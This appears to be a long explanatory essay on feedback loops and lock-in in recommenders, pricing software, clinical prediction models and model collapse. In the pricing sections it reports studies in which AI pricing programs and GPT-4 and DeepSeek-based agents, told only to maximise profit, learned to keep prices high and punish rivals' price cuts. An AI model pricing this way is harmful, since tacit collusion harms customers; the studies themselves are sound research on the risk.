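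To prove hysteresis, researchers would need to raise and lower, step by step, how strongly the feed favours particular posts, even if the gap had levelled off. An experiment also needs about 1,100 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 4,400 per group if half of that difference has faded.

### Meta's experiment on Facebook and Instagram

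*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known earlier experiment, run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers gave a random group of consenting users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people who kept the algorithm spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 69 per cent more material from untrustworthy sources and 43 per cent fewer uncivil posts than the algorithmic one. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other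 key attitudes.

This experiment only removed the algorithm; no group went from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. It corresponds to the last two rows of the table above, and if Gauthier and colleagues had studied only those rows, they too would have found no political effect. The Meta result therefore doesn't distinguish between an algorithm that never influenced attitudes and one whose influence persists or fades slowly after removal.

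Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might have been too short, that the platforms had existed for many years, or that people had other sources of information. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* adds that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds. The posts those friends shared may have reached participants partly because of the algorithm.

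Leaving a platform seems to have more effect than changing the order of its posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election lowered reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the preset significance threshold. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow, so it could undo an effect that remains when only the algorithm is switched off. This would fit the idea that reversal takes a larger intervention, but deactivation also removes posts that the algorithm played no part in showing.

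Recommendation algorithms may also change what people write. Iyer, who had worked for several years on Facebook's social effects, argues with a co-author in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* that ranking posts by engagement encourages people to produce divisive material, which may increase polarisation in the long term. None of these experiments could detect this effect, because changing the feeds of a few thousand readers leaves writers' incentives as they were. If the whole platform dropped the algorithm, writers might slowly adapt, or they might keep the style that had won them an audience.

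### Podcasts and videos

Effects on listening faded quickly in a much larger experiment at Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, some saw ten podcasts that a model chose based on their musical tastes, and the rest saw the ten most popular among people of their age, gender and country. Personalised recommendations raised podcast streams per person by 29 per cent and podcasts followed by 51 per cent. Among people who played any podcasts, the variety of categories each person heard was about 12 per cent lower in the personalised group.

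All these differences shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. The same happened to the differences in podcasts that people found for themselves elsewhere in the app. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues conclude that companies can "course correct" if they dislike the effects of personalisation.

Spotify removed the recommendations briefly after the test, then gave the personalised version to everyone in late May, so the later data can't show how long the effects would have lasted without recommendations. But the gap between the two groups closed while both were receiving the same treatment. There is therefore no sign that the first two weeks had pushed people into a separate stable state, though longer exposure might have done more.

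The result may differ from the one on X because posts from followed accounts keep appearing in X's chronological feed, while a followed podcast sits in a listener's library until the listener plays it. Holtz and colleagues also measured new activity in each two-week window, so the fading effect on follows probably means that people stopped adding extra podcasts, not that they removed the ones they had added.

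Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier studies of YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of what they already agree with. In one of the studies they cite, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories. When accounts with partisan histories began watching moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos. The home page recommendations changed more gradually. The experiment measured how long past viewing affects recommendations, and a person's opinions could last much longer.

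### A music chart turned upside down

A popularity chart is a simple kind of recommendation, and *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested how well a market recovers from a false one. In the experiment, 12,207 people visited an online market where they could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. The researchers inverted the chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and then let new downloads update the counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. The false chart also left popularity less closely related to appeal and reduced the total number of downloads.

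The chart stayed on throughout this experiment, so the results show what can happen after a bad start rather than after a chart is switched off. The outcome looks like path dependence for most songs, but the best songs were good enough to overcome their bad start.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation for such recoveries. If enough people choose the better option regardless of its popularity, their choices encourage others to do the same, and the option can recover from a small share. Suppose a fifth of listeners always choose the better of two songs, and the rest choose each song in proportion to its current share. If the better song starts at 10 per cent, it rises to 28, 42 and then 54 per cent in three rounds. If the other four-fifths instead choose whichever song is ahead, the better song rises to 20 per cent and stays there. As with the bread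 shelf and the police patrols, the outcome depends on whether people respond gradually or only once a cutoff is crossed.

### Opinion models with two stable states

Some mathematical models do give a recommender two stable outcomes at the same setting. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, represent an opinion as a number from −1 to 1. People average their opinions with those of their contacts, and also respond to a recommended position *u*, which they discount if it is far from their own view. If everyone starts with the same opinion *x*, the next opinion is

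*ax* + (1 − *a*)*u*e<sup>−*α*(*u* − *x*)²</sup>

Here *a* is the weight on other people's opinions, and *α* is how sharply people discount distant advice. With *α* = 4, a second stable state appears once *u* exceeds about 0.78.

Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0 and the platform recommends 0.7. Opinion gradually rises to 0.7. If the platform instead recommends 0.9 from the start, people largely dismiss the advice, and opinion settles at about 0.05. But if the platform first recommends 0.7, waits for opinion to rise, and then recommends 0.9, opinion rises to 0.9. Opinion therefore has two stable values when the recommendation is 0.9, and it reaches the higher one only if it is already above roughly 0.55.

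This result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone receives the same recommendation and discounts advice far from their own opinion equally sharply. Grünter and colleagues also show that a platform can avoid the lower state by tailoring its recommendations to each person's current opinion and moving people step by step. In their model, this brings everyone to the platform's target from any starting point.

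Switching the recommender off in this model leaves only averaging. If everyone has reached 0.9, they all stay there, because nothing in the model draws people back to their earlier views. Recommending 0 would return them to 0, so the effect is not irreversible in the sense used here. In a model where people tended to drift back to their old views, the effect would fade after the switch-off.

In voter models, people copy the opinions of others at random. *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information* (2020) adds a feed that pushes each person towards the opinion they have held most often. The population avoids polarisation only if this push is weak and the number of people is below a threshold. In *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022), a follow-up with more than two opinions, even a very weak push causes polarisation if the population is large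 enough. Without the feed, any finite population in these models eventually agrees, so switching the feed off would end the polarisation. This could take a very long time in a large population, though, and people might not agree on the opinion that would have won if there had never been a feed.

In other models, the recommender stays on and the starting point determines the outcome. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models one user and one recommender. Under identical settings, a user with a middling opinion can end up with mostly one kind of recommendation or mostly the other. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), if the platform keeps recommending an item that a user leans even slightly towards, the user's preferences eventually match it exactly. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes small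 initial differences growing into a stable, polarised state, and proposes mixing in some random recommendations to weaken the loop.

Another concern, from early simulations, is that recommenders make everyone alike. Chaney and colleagues (2018) retrained a simulated recommender on choices it had already influenced and found that users behaved more alike but were no better off. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes homogenisation as a recurring result of such simulations. Evidence from real platforms is less consistent. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) cites studies in which recommendations broadened what each person explored but concentrated overall demand on fewer items. At Spotify, by contrast, each listener's podcasts became less varied while listeners became less like one another.

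Averages can also hide large changes. In the model from *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a recommender can drastically change individual opinions while the population's distribution of opinions stays the same, because the individual changes offset one another. A survey that compared only group averages after a rollback could therefore show a full recovery even though few people had returned to their original views.

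## Can pricing algorithms hold a market at the wrong price?

Airlines, petrol stations and landlords use software that sets a price, records what sells at that price, and uses the records to set the next one. A wrong price can persist if the software misestimates how its prices affect sales, or if sales at that price don't show that another would be better. A price can also be bad for customers but profitable for sellers if competing programs learn not to undercut each other.

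### The airline that sells too many cheap seats

An airline usually sells similar seats at different fares. It holds some back from sale at the low fare in case someone later pays the full one, and it uses past full-fare sales to decide how many to hold back. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes how this can make full-fare sales fall repeatedly. Some people who would have paid the full fare buy a cheap ticket if they find one. If the forecast ignores this, weak full-fare sales lead the airline to hold back fewer seats. More cheap seats then go on sale, and full-fare sales fall again.

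Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the full fare is 300 and the low fare is 100, and every low-fare seat sells. Recorded full-fare demand is always 80 per cent of the number of seats protected for full-fare passengers, and the airline protects a number of seats equal to that recorded demand on the next flight.

| Flight | Protected seats | Full-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 15,600 |
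| 2 | 32 | 25.6 | 14,480 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 20.5 | 13,584 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 12,867 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 10,752 |

A protected seat earns 240 on average and an unprotected one earns 100, so the airline earns less with every seat it stops protecting. On each flight, its forecast of full-fare demand turns out too high. The airline naturally responds by lowering the forecast and protecting fewer seats, which causes the next shortfall.

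The spiral can stop before it reaches zero. Some travellers book only after the cheap seats have gone, so recorded demand might be 8 plus 60 per cent of the protected seats. Protection then falls from 40 to 32 as before, but levels off at 20. It settles at 20 from any starting level, as happens in other retraining loops whose feedback is weak enough.

Neither version involves hysteresis. A manager who overrides the forecast and protects 40 seats will record 32 full-fare sales on the next flight. But the spiral starts again as soon as the manager goes back to using the forecast, and reloading last year's software does not help if it contains the same mistake. To fix the problem permanently, the airline has to change what it counts, for example by estimating how many buyers of cheap tickets would have paid more.

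### A price that teaches the seller nothing

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who offers a price to one customer after another and sees whether each one buys. One of two demand curves is correct, and the seller does not know which. After each customer, the seller updates its belief, then charges the price it expects to bring in the most immediate revenue. Harrison and colleagues note that firms commonly use variants of this policy. *Dynamic pricing with demand model uncertainty*, a Stanford thesis on the same problem, shows that the seller's belief can get stuck at a "confounding value".

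Suppose two demand curves both predict that half of customers will buy at a price of 5. Each increase of 1 in the price lowers the share of buyers by 15 percentage points on the first curve and by 5 on the second. A seller who thinks the curves equally likely expects a fall of 10 points, which makes 5 the best price. Half the customers buy, as both curves predict, so the seller doesn't learn which curve is correct and keeps charging 5. If the second curve is correct, the best price is 7.50, which would earn 2.81 per customer instead of 2.50.

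A seller can fall into the trap without starting from an exactly even belief, because nearby beliefs tend to move towards it. A seller who leans slightly towards one curve charges slightly more or less than 5, so each customer's decision provides a little information. In this example, each purchase moves the belief about 12.5 per cent further from even, and each refusal moves it about 12.5 per cent closer. Purchases and refusals are about equally common, and one of each multiplies the distance by 1.125 × 0.875, or about 0.98. The distance therefore usually shrinks, though a run of purchases can free the seller from the trap.

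This seller sees every customer's decision, unlike a lender that refuses a whole group. It still learns nothing, so collecting more data at the same price would not help.

The thesis proposes constraining the policy as a remedy. In the example, a rule against charging close to 5 would be enough. At a price of 6, 35 per cent of customers buy if the first curve is correct and 45 per cent if the second is. After roughly 140 customers, the evidence would typically favour the correct curve by 20 to 1. Charging 6 during the trial would cost the seller about 0.40 per customer if the first curve is correct, and would raise revenue if the second is. The benefit would last, because a seller who knows the right curve has no reason to go back to 5.

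### Programs that learn not to undercut each other

In both examples so far, the seller loses money by its mistake and would gain from correcting it. Collusion is harder to end because the sellers profit from it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn to collude without any instruction to do so. They let two programs compete in a simulated market, using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every price in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the last period, so with 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one entry:

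new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best value in the next situation)

Here *α* is the learning rate, and *δ*, which Calvano and colleagues set at 0.95, is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this period's. The programs choose prices at random at first, then experiment less and less often.

A unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist would have charged about 1.9. In the main experiment, the programs earned on average 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. All sessions used the same settings, but among those where both programs settled on the same price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97, so chance events during learning had lasting effects.

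High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for one period and then let it choose freely again. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the first program once later periods were included.

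This is a direct test for a stable state because it disturbs the price and checks whether the price returns. A price that stays high for years is weaker evidence, since nothing may have disturbed it. After a small forced cut, both programs first cut their prices further and only then raised them. This would be unlikely if the system were just sliding back to its resting point, but it makes sense if the programs bring the price back by punishing undercutting.

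Calvano and colleagues also traced prices from each of the 225 possible starting pairs. In 92 per cent of sessions, every pair led back to the long-run prices. Once learning has finished, the market therefore usually has no second stable state at a lower price. If a regulator held prices down for a few periods and then stopped, they would rise again. The state accumulated in the programs' tables keeps prices high, and a brief price cut leaves it largely unchanged. But both programs stayed in use throughout the test, so it does not show what would happen if the firms withdrew them.

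### Unfamiliar rivals and slow learning

In another experiment, which comes closer to a withdrawal, Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, because most of what each program had learned applied only to its old rival. But the programs kept learning, and the gain recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the first training took. So if a firm replaced its program with a similar one, prices might fall and then rise again.

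The original learning was very slow, and at a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, and more than 2,000 years if they changed them daily. With *δ* at 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for less than 1 per cent of the same profit today, so a firm that discounts at this rate would gain almost nothing from collusion that took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning can reach collusive outcomes only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. They also object that the result depends on rivals committing to the same algorithm.

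Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that profits start to rise long before learning is complete and that firms can train their programs in simulations before using them. The point about simulations is only partly convincing, because the programs in their own study lost most of their coordination when matched with a new rival.

Language models are stronger evidence, because they need no separate training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a market like Calvano's. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. In 42 runs of 300 periods, prices generally ended above the competitive level. Profits came close to those of a monopoly under one version of the instructions. Prices were lower,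 but still above the competitive level, under another version that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The results also held for the newer GPT-5.2.

Each agent wrote notes for its next decision, so the researchers could alter the notes and rerun the experiment from that point. Inserting a sentence about avoiding price wars raised the next price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. These agents carry only the notes and the recent price history from one period to the next. Deleting them would be an easy rollback, but new agents reached high prices within 300 periods, so prices would probably soon rise again.

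Fish and colleagues found that prices also stayed high when the firms used different kinds of agent. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) examined such differences more closely, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
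|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm mattered a good deal, but a difference in model size barely did, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. Fish and colleagues' claim that collusion survives differences between sellers is therefore too general, at least for these agents. The results for four and five sellers suggest that the danger is greatest in markets with few competitors, such as the petrol market in a small town with two stations.

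### One model, two stable prices

Competing sellers may also ask the same language model what to charge. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which two sellers do this and the provider later retrains the language model on their results. Each seller charges either a high or a low price. In one case the theory covers, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. Each seller would therefore earn more by charging the low price, whatever its rival did.

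In each round, the language model favours the high price with probability *θ*. Each seller then receives the favoured price with probability *ρ*, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. A setting that makes the model's answers more random lowers *ρ*. Retraining compares the average profits from high and low prices, raising *θ* if high prices earned more and lowering it if low prices did. When *ρ* is large, both sellers usually get the same advice, so a seller charging the high price usually has a rival charging it too, which makes the high price look profitable. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a seller's own price from the effect of its rival's.

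With these profits, low prices are the only long-run outcome if *ρ* is below about 0.79. Between that level and 1, there are two stable states. One is *θ* = 0, and the other is

*θ*<sub>+</sub> = 1/2 + 1/2 √(1 − *s*), with *s* = 2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)/(2*ρ* − 1)²

The boundary between them, *θ*<sub>−</sub>, is the same expression with a minus sign before the root. When *ρ* = 0.9, the high state is at *θ* = 0.92 and the boundary is at 0.08. A language model that starts with no preference, at *θ* = 0.5, therefore moves to the high state, where both sellers charge the high price in about 75 per cent of rounds.

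Suppose a regulator requires more random answers. Lowering *ρ* to 0.8 reduces *θ* only to 0.67. Lowering it to 0.75 removes the high state, and *θ* falls towards zero. Once *θ* is below 0.08, the regulator can let *ρ* return to 0.9 and prices will stay low. This hysteresis could help customers, because a temporary rule would have a lasting effect.

The calculation assumes that each retraining uses a very large batch of data. With smaller batches, the language model can end up in either state by chance. Cao and Hu argue that because providers release updates only every 6 to 12 months, batches are large and the model is less likely to leave the high state. Their theory also assumes that the provider learns, directly or indirectly, how profitable each seller's prices were. It is unclear how often that happens. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices even though the providers did not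 train on their queries.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues (2024) studied the adoption of pricing software. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) cites their finding that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent. Cao and Hu cite a larger increase of 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The margin is what remains of the price after the station has paid for the fuel. If it were 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would add just over 2 cents at the pump.

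Keppo and colleagues report that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the software simply helped each station forecast demand or manage its costs, a station should have benefited whatever its rival used. Weaker competition explains the pattern better, though we can't tell from it whether the programs learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's did.

The same pattern suggests a way to test whether the effect reverses. If it depends entirely on both stations using the software, margins in a two-station market should fall back when either station drops it. If margins stayed high, the owners might have learned from the software how much customers would pay. Evidence about adoption cannot show which would happen.

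Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams and colleagues (2026) in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. On its own, this association is weaker evidence that AI pricing affects competition, since firms whose markups are already growing may be more likely to buy the software.

### Rental software and the RealPage cases

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that helps landlords set rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed lawsuits against it and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

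Software like this can also lower rents in a downturn. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that pricing algorithms make rents follow market conditions more closely. A landlord without the software might leave a flat empty instead of cutting the rent. A rent increase after adoption is not enough to show collusion, because the old rent may have been too low for the market. It is harder to determine whether landlords who share software charge more than they would if each used equally good forecasts independently.

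The courts have not answered that question in the renters' case. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices. Strupp reports that a filing of 15 October 2026 recorded the federal court's approval of the settlements.

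Governments also brought cases. The property manager Willow Bridge settled with the Justice Department in a federal lawsuit in North Carolina (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in the same litigation (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The District of Columbia reached deals worth $9.3 million with two more landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

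Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal data as support for the theory behind the US Justice Department's RealPage case, which targeted information sharing between landlords. The support is indirect because one agent in the experiment had less data than its rival, whereas a general restriction would leave all landlords with less. The experiment also began with the restriction in place, so it shows that limited data can make it harder for coordination to develop, but not that removing data ends existing coordination.

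The settlements determine who pays, but they don't show whether rents fall once landlords change how they set them. To find out, researchers would need to track the rents landlords ask of new tenants. Average rents would respond slowly even without lock-in, because many tenants are partway through a lease. Comparing buildings that used the software with others in the same city could be misleading, since landlords without it may have raised their rents when competitors did. Cities where few landlords used it would make a better comparison.

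If asking rents in the heavy-use cities stayed high, landlords might be keeping them there by watching one another's advertised rents. They might also still be coordinating through the modified software, so the researchers would need to separate landlords who had stopped using it from those who had only changed their settings.

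## Can a sound model be trained on data that an earlier model has shaped?

Deleting a model, such as a pricing program, erases what it learned but leaves the records made while it was in use. Whoever trains the next model on those records often does not know which ones the old model affected.

Suppose 40 per cent of intensive-care patients with a certain blood result die under ordinary care. A hospital's model flags anyone whose risk is above 30 per cent, and the flag prompts closer treatment, which cuts these patients' death rate to 20 per cent. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, their estimated risk is 20 per cent, so the model stops flagging them. Their death rate returns to 40 per cent, and the next retraining restores the flag. The model alternates for ever between flagging and not flagging these patients, like the forecast in retraining theory that can never come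 true.

Later patients do well again as soon as the flag returns, but the hospital's records now mix two risks for the same blood result. Unless the hospital noted whose treatment the flag changed, no one can separate the two.

### Simulated hospitals

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this loop with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They changed some recorded deaths to survivals, as if a correct warning had saved the patient, and then retrained the model. With the alarm threshold always set to catch 90 per cent of deaths, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retraining.

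An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports the figures behind the larger loss. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors, even though only 5 per cent of correct warnings had saved a life. Performance roughly levelled off after another round or two.

Those figures probably overstate the damage from successful warnings alone. The simulation also changed the recorded outcome to death for 1 per cent of the patients the model had correctly called safe, to represent neglect by doctors who relied on the prediction. If a tenth of patients die, this change alters nearly as many records as the successful warnings do. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining still harms a model when there is little or no neglect, but their main figures combine the two effects.

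One model can also distort the data used to train another, so a hospital could cause this problem without retraining any model. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed soon after a kidney injury. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injuries therefore also prevents some deaths, and a mortality model trained afterwards lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling loop in which doctors give only palliative care because a model falsely predicts death. They used data from 31,269 intensive-care stays, in which about 10 per cent of patients died, and started with a model that wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of survivors. Of every 100 patients, about 90 would otherwise survive. If doctors believed every prediction, 18 of those 90 would die, and the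 hospital would record 28 deaths instead of 10.

When doctors trusted the model that much, the false-alarm rate kept rising as the model was updated. A model that was never updated did better than one that kept learning from the altered records, although updating helped when there was no feedback. Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, while keeping all the older data slowed the damage. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. The feedback loop was considerably weaker when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

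The two studies had different results on how easily a developer can repair the data. Adam and colleagues came close to the best possible result by discarding every new patient the model had flagged. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose care a prediction had changed, and tried marking them in the data, but neither method recovered the lost specificity. A repair that works for one kind of loop may therefore not work for another.

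### When good accuracy is a bad sign

Hospitals often monitor a deployed model's accuracy, but this can be misleading. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a clinic that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with a poor predicted survival, although these patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy.

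Suppose that, with treatment, 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 per cent of those with slow-growing ones survive for six months. Without treatment, survival in the first group falls to 20 per cent. If the groups are equally large and the clinic stops treating the first because a model predicts poor survival, the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half) rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks better because the patients it marked as hopeless now die sooner, and retraining it on the new records would confirm its forecast. The clinic could raise survival again by treating everyone, but those records include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they provide no evidence that treatment would help.

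A model that helps patients can look less accurate over time, because each patient saved by a warning counts as a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a model whose predicted risks match outcomes both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, and so is useless for deciding treatment. A hospital that keeps models while they stay accurate and withdraws them when accuracy falls could therefore keep the useless models and withdraw the helpful ones.

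### Scotland's admission score

This problem has already arisen in Scotland, where the national health service estimates almost everyone's risk of emergency hospital admission each month. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built the fourth version of the scoring model from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores during those years. If a high score led a doctor to give care that kept someone out of hospital, the fourth version would underestimate the risk for similar people.

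Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the old and new scores. This guards against dangerous underestimates, but it slightly reduces accuracy and requires keeping a model from 2012 in service. They did not measure how much the old scores had changed admissions, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Leaving a model without retraining for years has its own risks. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems that nobody retrained and found that the predicted risks of all four drifted away from actual outcomes. But a test model that Liley and colleagues trained on 2014 data still worked as well in 2017, so how soon a hospital has to retrain varies a good deal. Kopanitsa excluded retrained systems, so the evidence that retraining does damage still comes from simulations.

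### Models that label their own training data

On the internet, a model's outputs can enter the training data directly. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of software that tags photographs. Some users accept its tags and post the tagged pictures, which the developer later collects to train the next version.

Let each round add *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. Suppose the model's outputs are never more biased than its training data by more than *δ*. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total added bias then never exceeds

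(*m* + *k*)*δ*/*m*

Human labels limit the error by continually diluting it. If the training data have levelled off with extra bias *B*, the model's labels have at most *B* + *δ* and the human labels have none. The average for a new batch is then *k*(*B* + *δ*)/(*m* + *k*). Setting this equal to *B* gives *B* = *kδ*/*m*, and adding the model's own *δ* gives the formula. If *δ* is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when the model supplies half the new labels and 10 points when it supplies 90 per cent, and there is no limit when it supplies them all.

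The size of *δ* depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely tag calls them all nurses. If it tags half the new pictures, the share of women tagged as nurses in the training data drifts from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that tags a random two-thirds as nurses gets more individual tags wrong but leaves the share unchanged. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments with language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over the rounds, but much less when the models sampled their words than when they searched for the most likely sentence.

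The proof assumes that the human labels always follow the same pattern. If the world changes, always choosing the likeliest tag can produce hysteresis. Suppose the share of nurses gradually falls, and the developer retrains on new pictures only:

| Share of new tags from the model | Model switches to "doctor" when nurses fall below | Model switches back when nurses rise above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
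| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 50% or more | never | never |

When the model supplies 20 per cent of the tags, both answers are stable as long as nurses make up between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of the women. When it supplies 50 per cent or more, the model never changes its answer, however much the share of nurses changes. The developer can still reverse this by turning off automatic tagging and retraining on human tags alone.

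### Replacing real data or adding to it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes how models degrade when each generation learns from the output of the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that this collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it.

Suppose 10 per cent of texts use a regional spelling. Each generation of a model learns from 100 texts and writes 100 more, using the spelling at the same rate as in the texts it learned from, apart from random variation. If each generation learns only from the previous one's texts, the proportion drifts randomly until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent, which takes about 65 generations on average. Nine times out of ten the spelling disappears, and further retraining on the model's texts cannot bring it back.

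If each generation is instead trained on all the texts so far, including the original 100, each new batch has less influence than the one before. The proportion settles, but chance leaves a modest permanent error, typically about 4 percentage points, compared with 3 for the original sample alone. This is the same urn model used for predictive policing, with 100 balls added at a time.

The two findings are compatible, and the remaining dispute is largely about which kind of training developers will use in the future. Developers can keep old text, but it contains nothing about recent events, and newer text increasingly includes models' writing. Developers also filter what they collect, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effects of human filtering, and of adding fresh real data in each round, for later work. Evidence against one kind of collapse also does not rule out other kinds. Gerstgrasser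 and colleagues point out that researchers have used the word for several different failures, including errors that grow without limit, outputs that narrow to a few types, and outputs that become uniform.

### Do language models narrow what people think?

New human text might not be independent of earlier models, because people read what models write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs.

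In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 users and one language model try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy observations and combines them with the language model's estimate, which is itself a combination of the users' estimates. Nobody allows for this, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. If the language model gives each user's confidence a weight of *λ*<sub>1</sub>, and each user gives the language model's confidence a weight of *λ*<sub>2</sub>, one trip around the loop multiplies existing confidence by

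(*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so repeated evidence fades and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so confidence in the earliest estimates grows much faster than new observations arrive, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. The outcome is path dependent because which wrong answer the group reaches depends on early chance errors.

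Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their equations do not make it irreversible in the sense used here. In these equations, each user keeps a separate tally of their own observations, which the language model never alters. If users stop listening to the language model, they return at once to that tally, which by then is accurate. Lock-in would be permanent only if people could not separate what they saw from what they were told, which may be true of real people.

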